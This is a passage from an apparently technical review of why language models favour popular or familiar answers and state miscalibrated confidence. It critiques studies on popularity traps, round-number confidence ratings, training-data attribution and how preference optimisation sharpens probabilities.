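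The paper's main evidence for a bias is the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. This correlation averaged −0.88 on the trap questions, and for several models it was −0.87. But every wrong option in these questions is more popular than the right one, so any error means choosing a more popular option, whatever the reason for the error. Suppose a model has no preference for popular options, gets 44% of these questions right, and otherwise picks at random among the wrong options. Its correlation will still be −0.91 if the four options have the same levels of popularity in every question.

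The same problem affects the evidence on confidence. In the trap, with questions from the MuSiQue dataset, average confidence was about 52% for the most popular choices and 53% for the least popular. Accuracy was 3.5% for the most popular and 46% for the least popular. Very popular options are almost never right in this test, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of extreme overconfidence in famous answers. A model with good calibration on ordinary questions would show a similar gap, because it would have no information that the researchers had excluded popular right answers.

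Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, an assistant built from a Mistral model using preference optimisation, both had a correlation of −0.87. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation does not reduce the bias. Under this design, however, a model without any bias could have much the same correlation, so the equal correlations don't show whether the training changed the bias.

The reverse control should have produced a strong positive correlation for the same reason, but the average was only 0.19, probably because the researchers used the baseline options whenever they couldn't find three wrong answers less popular than the right one. Right answers in these datasets are mostly obscure, so this may have happened often. On MuSiQue, the models' choices in this setting were on average slightly more popular than the right answers, which would be impossible if all the wrong options were less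 popular.

Abdallah and colleagues also point out that 29% of errors in the trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse control. They attribute these errors to popularity rather than missing knowledge. But average accuracy was nearly the same in the two settings, so models must have gotten about as many questions right in the trap and wrong in the control. Changing the wrong options can make a model's answer right or wrong for reasons unrelated to popularity.

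The direct contest is stronger evidence because it lowered accuracy. On MuSiQue, four models that the researchers highlight scored 3 to 6 percentage points below the baseline. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, fell from 41.0% to 34.8%. The average loss over all models and datasets was 2.4 points. Famous options may also have been a little more plausible, since popularity had a weak positive correlation (about 0.2) with GPT-4o's plausibility ratings.

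Questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" also test for a preference for popular names, because all three named options are wrong. Models chose the most popular name 34% of the time and the correct option 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. The popular name was therefore about a quarter more likely to be chosen than each obscure one. The low accuracy mostly reflects a tendency to avoid "None of the above", and this tendency varied widely between models. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B got 3% of these questions right and DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 69%.

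Larger commercial models lost accuracy on the trap questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops are larger than any average effect of the trap on the open models, and they don't depend on the flawed correlation. However, the reported figures for these models are inconsistent. Claude reportedly chose one of the two most popular options, which are always wrong, in 50.5% of trap questions, yet it answered only 41.3% incorrectly. Until someone reproduces the drops, they are tentative evidence that strong models also tend to choose popular options.

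### Removing popularity from the choice

PopDebias treats a model's probability for an option as the product of a preference for popular names and a belief about the question. To remove the preference, it multiplies each probability by

weight = 1 − b × (popularity of the option / highest popularity among the options)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number b is an estimate of how strong the bias is on that question. In a worked example from Abdallah and colleagues, b is 0.73:

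| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

The answer changes from A to C. When the model was confident and one option stands out in popularity, a further step moves all the probabilities towards 25%. Here, that lowers confidence in C to 28%.

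In the popular trap, this correction raised average accuracy by 32 points. Most of that gain is probably due to the test's design. The right answer is always the least popular option, so any method that penalises popularity will do well, and someone who knew nothing about the questions could score 100% by always choosing the most obscure name. The 7-point gain in the baseline is more informative, although penalising popularity also helps there because the right answers are mostly obscure. In the reverse control, the gain was 2.5 points.

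Calibration followed the same pattern. On one dataset, the correction cut Llama 3 8B's ECE in the trap by 67%, from 0.194 to 0.064. The reductions for the two models shown were 16% to 21% in the baseline and 7% to 11% in the reverse control. PopDebias needs a small set of questions with known answers to learn how to estimate b. If the right answers in that set are more obscure than the right answers to users' questions, the correction could push models away from famous answers that are right.

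### When the prompt supplies the information

When a prompt gives the relevant facts or odds, a model doesn't need to rely on memory, so how often a name appears in its training data should not matter.

Gottesman and colleagues gave a model prompts that stated a false fact and then asked for it, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". A prompt succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". The model followed the prompt most often when the original answer had rarely appeared with the subject in training. After about one pass through the data, it became less likely to follow prompts that contradicted strongly associated pairs. Frequent associations can therefore override the prompt. But the model was also more likely to give the new answer when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject, so familiarity with a false answer didn't make the model more likely to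 repeat it.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested language models with prompts that state the odds. In one prompt, Tommy takes a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to name its colour. A calibrated model should give "red" a probability of about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

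The researchers built about 165,000 colour problems of this kind, along with word problems about trees struck by lightning and similar events. They measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. On the colour problems, a rule that always puts 100% on the larger group scores 0.47, and a rule that puts 70% on it scores 0.15. The 12 chat models scored between 0.30 and 0.55, all worse than the 70% rule. On the word problems, no model did better than always choosing the larger group.

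Wagner and Abend's argument about the biased coin could justify some of this, because a model meant to name the most likely colour should always say "red". But the prompts told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers, and many of the errors don't fit either goal. With 51 purple items listed first and 98 white ones second, GPT-4o-mini gave purple a probability of 99.8%, when the correct figure was 34%. It tended to choose the first colour when white came second, and the larger group when white came first. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the second option instead. The identity and order of the words outweighed the odds given in the prompt.

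Lovering and colleagues also tested whether calibration was related to how often the numbers appear in text. They counted each number in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and measured the gap in frequency between the two numbers in each problem. In base models, larger gaps were associated with worse calibration, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 on colours and 0.46 to 0.65 on word problems. In chat models, the correlations on colours ranged from −0.61 to 0.57, so for some of them larger gaps were associated with better calibration.

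This reversal may have little to do with frequency. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so a pair with a large gap in frequency often also has lopsided odds, such as 1 to 10. A model that splits its probability evenly does badly on lopsided odds, while one that puts it all on the larger group does well. The base models' probabilities were more spread out and the chat models' more concentrated, which could produce correlations of opposite sign even if number frequency had no effect. Base models also gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours on offer, which makes their results harder to interpret.

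### Experiments that change the frequencies

The most direct way to test whether frequency causes a model to prefer an answer is to change the training data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to a saved checkpoint, edited the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. To test whether co-occurrence teaches a model that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they could edit documents so that "Paris" and "France" no longer appear together. Adding or removing documents where such terms appear together could promote or suppress the learning of a fact, but didn't always. They conclude that co-occurrence is not the only cause of this learning, and that existing methods don't find all the documents that matter.

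*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined how often a more popular fact displaces a less popular one when the two share part of their wording. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two facts' frequencies, so increasing the ratio from 2 to 20 would raise the error rate as much as increasing it from 20 to 200. The error rate also rose with the logarithm of model size.

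In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a familiar association leads a model to a wrong answer even though it seems to have learned the right one. In their example, the model is asked whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the act All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. Both men recorded for the label, but the researchers suspect that the model associates it more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

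Researchers tested the effect of frequency by inventing 50 pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The researchers then trained three existing models further on data in which one shared fact appeared more often with one person, and another shared fact appeared more often with the other. If frequency matters, mentioning a shared fact should make the model more likely to choose the person who appeared with it more often, even though the fact is true of both.

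All three models moved in that direction, and the effect grew with the imbalance in frequency. At the largest imbalance, switching from one fact to the other changed the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.76 per token in Ministral 3, 1.26 in Qwen2.5 and 1.07 in Llama 3.2. With no imbalance, every factor was below 1.03. The researchers updated only the last four layers of each model, so the effect of frequency throughout pretraining could be larger or smaller.

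Strong associations also help models give right answers. In a separate test on questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues blanked out one clue at a time and measured how far the model's preference shifted. The average shift was 0.50 when the model had been right and 0.45 when it had been wrong. But 19% of pairs of clues pulled towards different people when the model was wrong, compared with 14% when it was right.

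These experiments show that frequency can cause a model to prefer one answer over another, but not that it causes overconfidence, because a model that learns a real regularity should also become more confident. To test whether frequency causes overconfidence, researchers would have to make an invented name more common in the training text without making it correct more often, and then compare the model's confidence in that name with how often the name is correct.

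## Where stated confidence comes from

A model produces the number in "I am 90% sure" the same way it produces any other text. Frequency in the training data can therefore affect stated confidence in two ways. It can make the model more confident in a famous name, or lead the model to write a particular number because that number is common in statements of confidence.

Suppose four in ten statements of confidence in the training text give the figure 95%, and no other figure appears in more than two in ten. If the model can't predict which figure goes with which question, its loss is lowest when it gives "95" a probability of 40% every time. Greedy decoding then produces 95% for every question, however often the model's answers are right. A model that learned to vary the figure would still be predicting how sure a human writer would be, and the writer may have known answers that the model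 gets wrong.

### The numbers models write most often

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of all ratings | Accuracy at that rating |
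|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |

The last column suggests overconfidence, but it conflicts with the paper's reported AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. Gemini gave so many ratings of 100, and its accuracy was so similar at 100 and below, that the AUROC could not exceed about 0.64 on any of the three question sets. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the paper's comparisons of how well ratings separate right from wrong answers are tentative.

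The models favored certain numbers even when the scale changed. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted values were multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of each model's ratings. Up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still gave ratings near the top.

A model writes the same high number for most questions, which is a bigger problem than rounding to multiples of five, since rounding moves a whole number by at most two points. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.08 to 0.05. That scale has 21 values, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so switching to it barely changes the precision of a model that already rounds to fives. If the improvement is real, it may come from replacing familiar figures such as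 95 with less familiar ones such as 19.

Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because these are common in pretraining text, but they didn't count numbers in any corpus. They show that two open models put 92% and 94% of the probability of their leading tokens on multiples of five, and that this share rises and falls with how often the models write such numbers. Greedy decoding would produce that correlation whatever the cause of the preference. People also round when they say how sure they are, so the models may have learned to round from statements of confidence rather than from the overall frequency of each number.

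Decoding accounts for some of the repetition. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different confidence values on any of four datasets. Taking a probability-weighted average of the digits the model could have written produced at least 630 different values. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 60% and "70" a probability of 40% on one question, and 90% and 10% on another. It writes the more likely value, 95, both times, but the averages are 85 and 92.5.

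Averaging helps less when nearly all the probability is on one number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to choose a number. In the last setting, most of the probability was on "5", which meant "certain".

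### Tracing confidence to training documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. Their method, TracVC, first has a model answer a question and then give the probability that its answer is correct. A keyword search then finds the ten training documents that best match the question and answer, and the ten that best match the confidence request and the stated number. The first ten are about the subject of the question, while the second ten may share only words such as "confidence" and "probability" with the exchange.

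TracVC then estimates how much each document influenced the model. A gradient describes how small changes to a model's parameters would change its loss on a text. If two texts have similar gradients, a training step on one should also lower the loss on the other. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the gradient for the training document and the gradient for the whole exchange (the question, answer, request and stated confidence).

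Finally, the method compares every content document with every confidence document. Ten of each give 100 pairs per question, and the result is

ratio = pairs in which the content document scores higher / pairs in which the confidence document scores higher

A ratio below 1 means that the confidence documents score higher more often than the content documents. Across five sets of questions, with pretraining and post-training data combined, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. Content documents therefore scored higher in about 44%, 59% and 54% of the pairs, respectively. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

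Post-training had no consistent effect on the ratio. DPO or RLVR raised it for OLMo-7B and for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, but not for the two OLMo2 models. The ratios generally stayed on the same side of 1 throughout post-training, so Xia and colleagues think pretraining may largely determine which kind of document dominates.

The ratios are weak evidence about the stated number, because they hardly changed when the researchers removed that number from the exchange. Without it, OLMo2-13B scored 0.75 and OLMo2-7B scored 1.41. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. It could also mean that the score mostly reflects the rest of the exchange, which is much longer than a number such as "0.9".

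The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how the scores are summarised. Its confidence documents scored higher in more pairs, but its content documents had higher average scores. And a model has to learn from text what a probability is and how to write one, so documents about confidence could have a strong influence even on a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated.

Gradient similarity also doesn't establish cause. Xia and colleagues didn't remove any documents and retrain a model to see whether its confidence changed. Their keyword search can miss documents that express the same fact in other words, and ten documents are a tiny sample of a pretraining corpus. A direct test of frequency would make "95%" more or less common in the training data's confidence statements, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model stated 95% confidence more or less often to match.

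### Evidence that the number carries information

Some models state confidence that separates their right answers from their wrong ones well, which they could not do by repeating a common number. In the trivia tests by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote alongside their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further samples had much lower AUROCs, at 0.765 and 0.790 respectively.

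Stated confidence was fairly low even on mistakes that the models repeated. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.956 means that its errors ranked, on average, below about 96% of its right answers in confidence. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in every further sample. Even if those four accounted for the entire shortfall from an AUROC of 1, they would still have ranked below about 90% of the right answers on average. The same calculation gives 75% for Claude's two repeated errors. These figures could easily change with so few errors, but they suggest that stated confidence can help identify errors that repeated sampling misses.

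Lower stated confidence was a weaker sign of error in longer text. In the biographical claims that Meyer and colleagues checked against Wikipedia, DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 92% on the 83 supported claims and 83% on the five contradicted ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. They copied the model's internal activations from the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. The model therefore does much of its evaluation of an answer before it writes the confidence number, and the number depends on that evaluation.

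The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Even so, the stated number predicted errors less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Part of the extra information in the activations could be how familiar the names in the question and answer are to the model, but the researchers didn't test this. If so, the names' frequency in the training data would affect stated confidence through the model's evaluation of its answer, in addition to any effect on the choice of digits.

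Other studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which one is better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

### Does internal confidence affect what a model does?

If a model uses its internal confidence, that confidence should affect decisions such as whether to answer a question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o was more likely to abstain on questions where its confidence, measured by rescaled token probabilities, had been lower the first time. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

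To test for cause, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed the questions. They calculated the average difference between its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this difference on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

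This result is less surprising given how the researchers chose the 50 questions. They used the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option, so the difference they added may have represented a tendency to abstain as much as a belief about being right.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. However, it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's activations just before it answered gave no more information about correctness than its token probabilities did. A model can therefore use its confidence to decide when to answer and still answer when it is confidently wrong, as it might be about a famous name.

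### Too little change between hard and easy questions

Stated confidence that stays near a default value will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all tests, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. Models were overconfident on law-school logic problems, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

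These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

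p = Σ S_i × q_i, over all ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance of living to age i, given the person's sex and minimum age, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the correct confidence for their guesses was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the correct confidence was 92.0%. Their guesses were nearly as good as possible, so the errors were mostly in the stated confidence.

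The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where a model that made the best possible guesses but never changed its confidence would score 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The correlation between stated and correct probabilities averaged 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six, although all eleven were prompted to work step by step.

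Rounding had little to do with this. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a multiple of 5% in 98.8% of its responses, but its ECE was only 0.063. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 18% of its responses, about the rate expected by chance. This shows that the preference for round numbers can disappear when a model can work out a probability. LifeEval is unusual, because few factual questions come with a table for calculating the odds.

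The same pattern can look like an effect of frequency, because rare facts are harder. In the 2024 test by Ni and colleagues on celebrities and their parents, ChatGPT also labelled its answers "certain" or "uncertain". On the common questions, it was certain of 77% of its answers and right on 58%. On the uncommon ones, it was certain of 44% and right on 13%. Stated confidence fell on the uncommon questions, but accuracy fell further, so the gap grew from 19 to 30 percentage points. Frequency could produce this result by changing only accuracy, if the model's stated confidence responds too weakly to any kind of difficulty.

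### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If stated confidence is unreliable because models learned it from people's statements, training them on their own accuracy might help. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering a question, the probability that the original model gave to the right option.

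Before training, the models' written predictions were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training. The 0.73 comes from a small added component that converts the models' activations into a number, so some of the gain may come from bypassing written text.

The trained predictions could follow either of two things. One was accuracy, and the other was how concentrated the model's answers were, which the researchers define as

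consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. Consistency is 0 when the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability, whether or not that option is right.

On arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics absent from its training, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Yax and colleagues found the same switch when they tested the models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

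A competent model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer, so consistency is a useful clue to correctness. But consistency doesn't reveal errors that the model always repeats. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy both when it was reliably right and when it was reliably wrong. It never predicted accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

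The misnamed director would be an error of this kind. If a model gives the right director a probability of 30%, the famous one 20% and two others 25% each, its consistency is about 0.01. If the famous name's frequency in the training text raises its probability to 90% and leaves the other three with about 3% each, consistency rises to 0.69, while the probability of the right name falls by a factor of nine. A confidence signal based on consistency would therefore rise because the model favors the famous but wrong name.

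Yax and colleagues didn't measure popularity, and they tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning. DeepSeek gave low confidence to some of the mistakes it repeated, which suggests that larger models may have other clues that an answer is wrong, at least on trivia. Graded questions about obscure films could teach a smaller model that it is usually wrong about them. The results on arithmetic suggest that this training would work for similar questions, but developers would need graded examples from every subject in which the model repeats popular errors.

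## How preference optimisation can favour familiar and assertive answers

Preference optimisation seldom rewards correctness directly. Raters can reward accuracy only as far as they recognise it. They may also prefer familiar text or confident wording, and the training method can amplify a slight preference until the model almost always follows it.

### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, the reward model gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y). Training then looks for the model π that maximises

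average of r(y) over π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, and β sets its strength. The optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and put the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

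β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). The odds that a rater prefers A are then exp(r(A) − r(B)), and the optimum becomes

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1/β)

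If 60% of raters prefer A and there are only two responses, the optimum gives A these probabilities:

| A's probability in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The formula for the reward implies that any model π is the optimum for the reward β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when a rater compares two responses, so the language model itself predicts that the rater will prefer A with probability

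σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). DPO adjusts π to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If A and B start out equally likely and 60% of raters choose A, the best fit at β = 0.1 again gives A 98%.

That result requires several raters to judge the same pair. If each pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and it never reaches a minimum. Xie and colleagues also point out that the loss depends on relative probabilities, not absolute ones. If both responses start at 10%, raising the chosen one to 20% reduces the loss as much as lowering the rejected one to 5%, although the chosen response ends up twice as probable in the first case.

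### What the reference model passes on

Preference optimisation preserves the relative frequencies learned in pretraining wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between answers. Suppose the reference model is asked who directed a film, and gives a famous director a probability of 40% and the correct one 30%. If raters know nothing about the film and score both names equally, the optimal policy keeps their probabilities in a ratio of 4 to 3. Greedy decoding therefore still produces the famous name.

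Raters can overturn such a lead more easily when β is low, because the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.1, the right name would move narrowly ahead if 51% of raters preferred it. At β = 1, more than 57% would have to prefer it. If the famous name started out 100 times as probable as the right one, these figures would be 61% and 99%, so a strong penalty can preserve text frequencies even against a clear majority of raters.

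Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the aligned model would inherit the reference model's frequencies even if the reward model reproduced human preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't remove this bias.

### From a mild preference to near-certainty

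At β = 0.1, a 60% preference for one of two equally likely answers gives the preferred answer a probability of 98%. Xiao and colleagues note that with no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to raise that probability to 100%. Xie and colleagues argue that PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, moves probability towards any response with a slight advantage until the model is nearly certain. But the objective they analyse limits only the size of each training step. If it also penalises total distance from the reference model, the optimum depends on β, and at β = 1 a 60% preference gives a probability of only 60%.

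Whether this amplification causes overconfidence depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 60% of raters prefer one answer and the model gives that answer a probability of 98%. The model is calibrated if the majority is right on 98 of the questions, but overconfident by 38 percentage points if the majority is right on only 60. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognising the right answer, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. The majority will be right much less often if the raters share a misconception or rely on the same misleading cue.

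Preference optimisation can also amplify preferences that concern only style. Suppose a model names Paris in 70% of its curt replies and in 70% of its polite ones. If raters favour politeness, training may remove nearly all the curt replies, but the model will still name Paris 70% of the time. Individual polite replies become more probable without any change in the model's semantic confidence.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a related problem, in which the reference model favours one response so strongly that raters' preferences have little effect. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the response that most raters prefer has a probability of only 1.5% at β = 1, because the reference model assigned it 1%.

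To look for this in practice, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt in a set of conversations. Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B often assigned one response nearly all of the pair's relative probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length partly explain this. If tokens have an average probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less probable. Two responses of different lengths can express the same view, so these measurements don't establish that the models discard minority opinions.

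Their remedy, called preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability out. Training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), so the optimal π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). A 60% preference therefore gives a probability of 60%, regardless of the reference model's frequencies. They prove that this is the only such bonus that makes probabilities match preferences for every reward, apart from added terms that don't change the optimum.

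But the reference model also keeps the text readable. When it was removed, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold. This version reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

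Matching raters' preferences makes sense for matters of opinion, and Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts without a single correct answer. On a factual question, if a model assigned an answer 60% probability because 60% of raters preferred it, that probability might not match the answer's chance of being correct.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a less drastic change, which is to weight the two terms of the usual penalty separately. One term rewards spreading probability out, and the other rewards staying with text that is probable under the reference model. If the first has a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.1, the optimum is proportional to the square root of the reference probability times exp(r/0.2). If one of two equally likely answers is preferred 60% of the time, its probability after training is then 88% instead of 98%. Differences in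 frequency inherited from pretraining also shrink.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Amplifying raters' preferences doesn't necessarily favour frequent answers, since raters may prefer a response the model was initially unlikely to give. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do lean towards text that is typical of what people write. They cite psychological research finding that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as better and more truthful. For the same reason, a rater who can't check a film's director might find a familiar name more believable.

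The researchers use the log probability from a base model as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power changes their relative probabilities. When α equals β, the power is 2, so three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This is sharpening in the strict sense, because the most probable response always gains probability. If the original 0.5 was calibrated, the model is now overconfident by 0.16 on its leading answer, because that answer is right no more often than before.

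Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as decoding at a temperature of 0.5, except that training builds the change into the model. For single-token answers, a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities. But if raters prefer typical text more strongly on some subjects than on others, no single temperature will undo the effect on all of them.

Sharpening can change which answer is most likely, because it acts on whole responses rather than their meanings. In the earlier example, the right answer has 60% of the probability, split evenly over three wordings, and the wrong answer has 40% in a single wording. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.04 for each wording of the right answer and 0.16 for the wrong one. After rescaling, the right answer has 43% and the wrong one 57%. Sharpening therefore favours answers that people nearly always word the same way, whether or not they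 are true.

### How strong is the evidence for a typicality bias?

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. It tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs where both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

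These values can't be used directly in the formula for the power. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which is T times as large for a response of T tokens. Inserting 0.57 with β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7. If the reward depends on the average per token, the power for responses of equal length is 1 + α/(Tβ), or about 1.06 for 100 tokens. For two-token answers the power would be 3.9, but only if a preference measured on longer responses applied equally to answers consisting only of a name.

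Two responses with equal correctness ratings can still differ in quality. A clear, relevant reply is both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, so part of the estimated α could reflect real differences in quality.

The same problem affects a second test, which measured the probabilities that five base models assigned to the preferred and rejected responses in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues treat any figure above 50% as a sign of bias, but a model that had learned to predict good writing would also score above 50%. In one of the datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than human raters.

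Most of the paper's other evidence concerns tasks with many acceptable answers, such as poems, stories, jokes and simulated conversations. The closest it comes to factual recall is a set of 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each. Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state. With the technique that gives the paper its name, which asks for a list of responses with a probability for each, the model named 20 different states and gave "California" 5 times. Averaged over the tested models, direct requests produced 10% of the valid answers and the new technique produced 67%. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 64%, so the probabilities added little.

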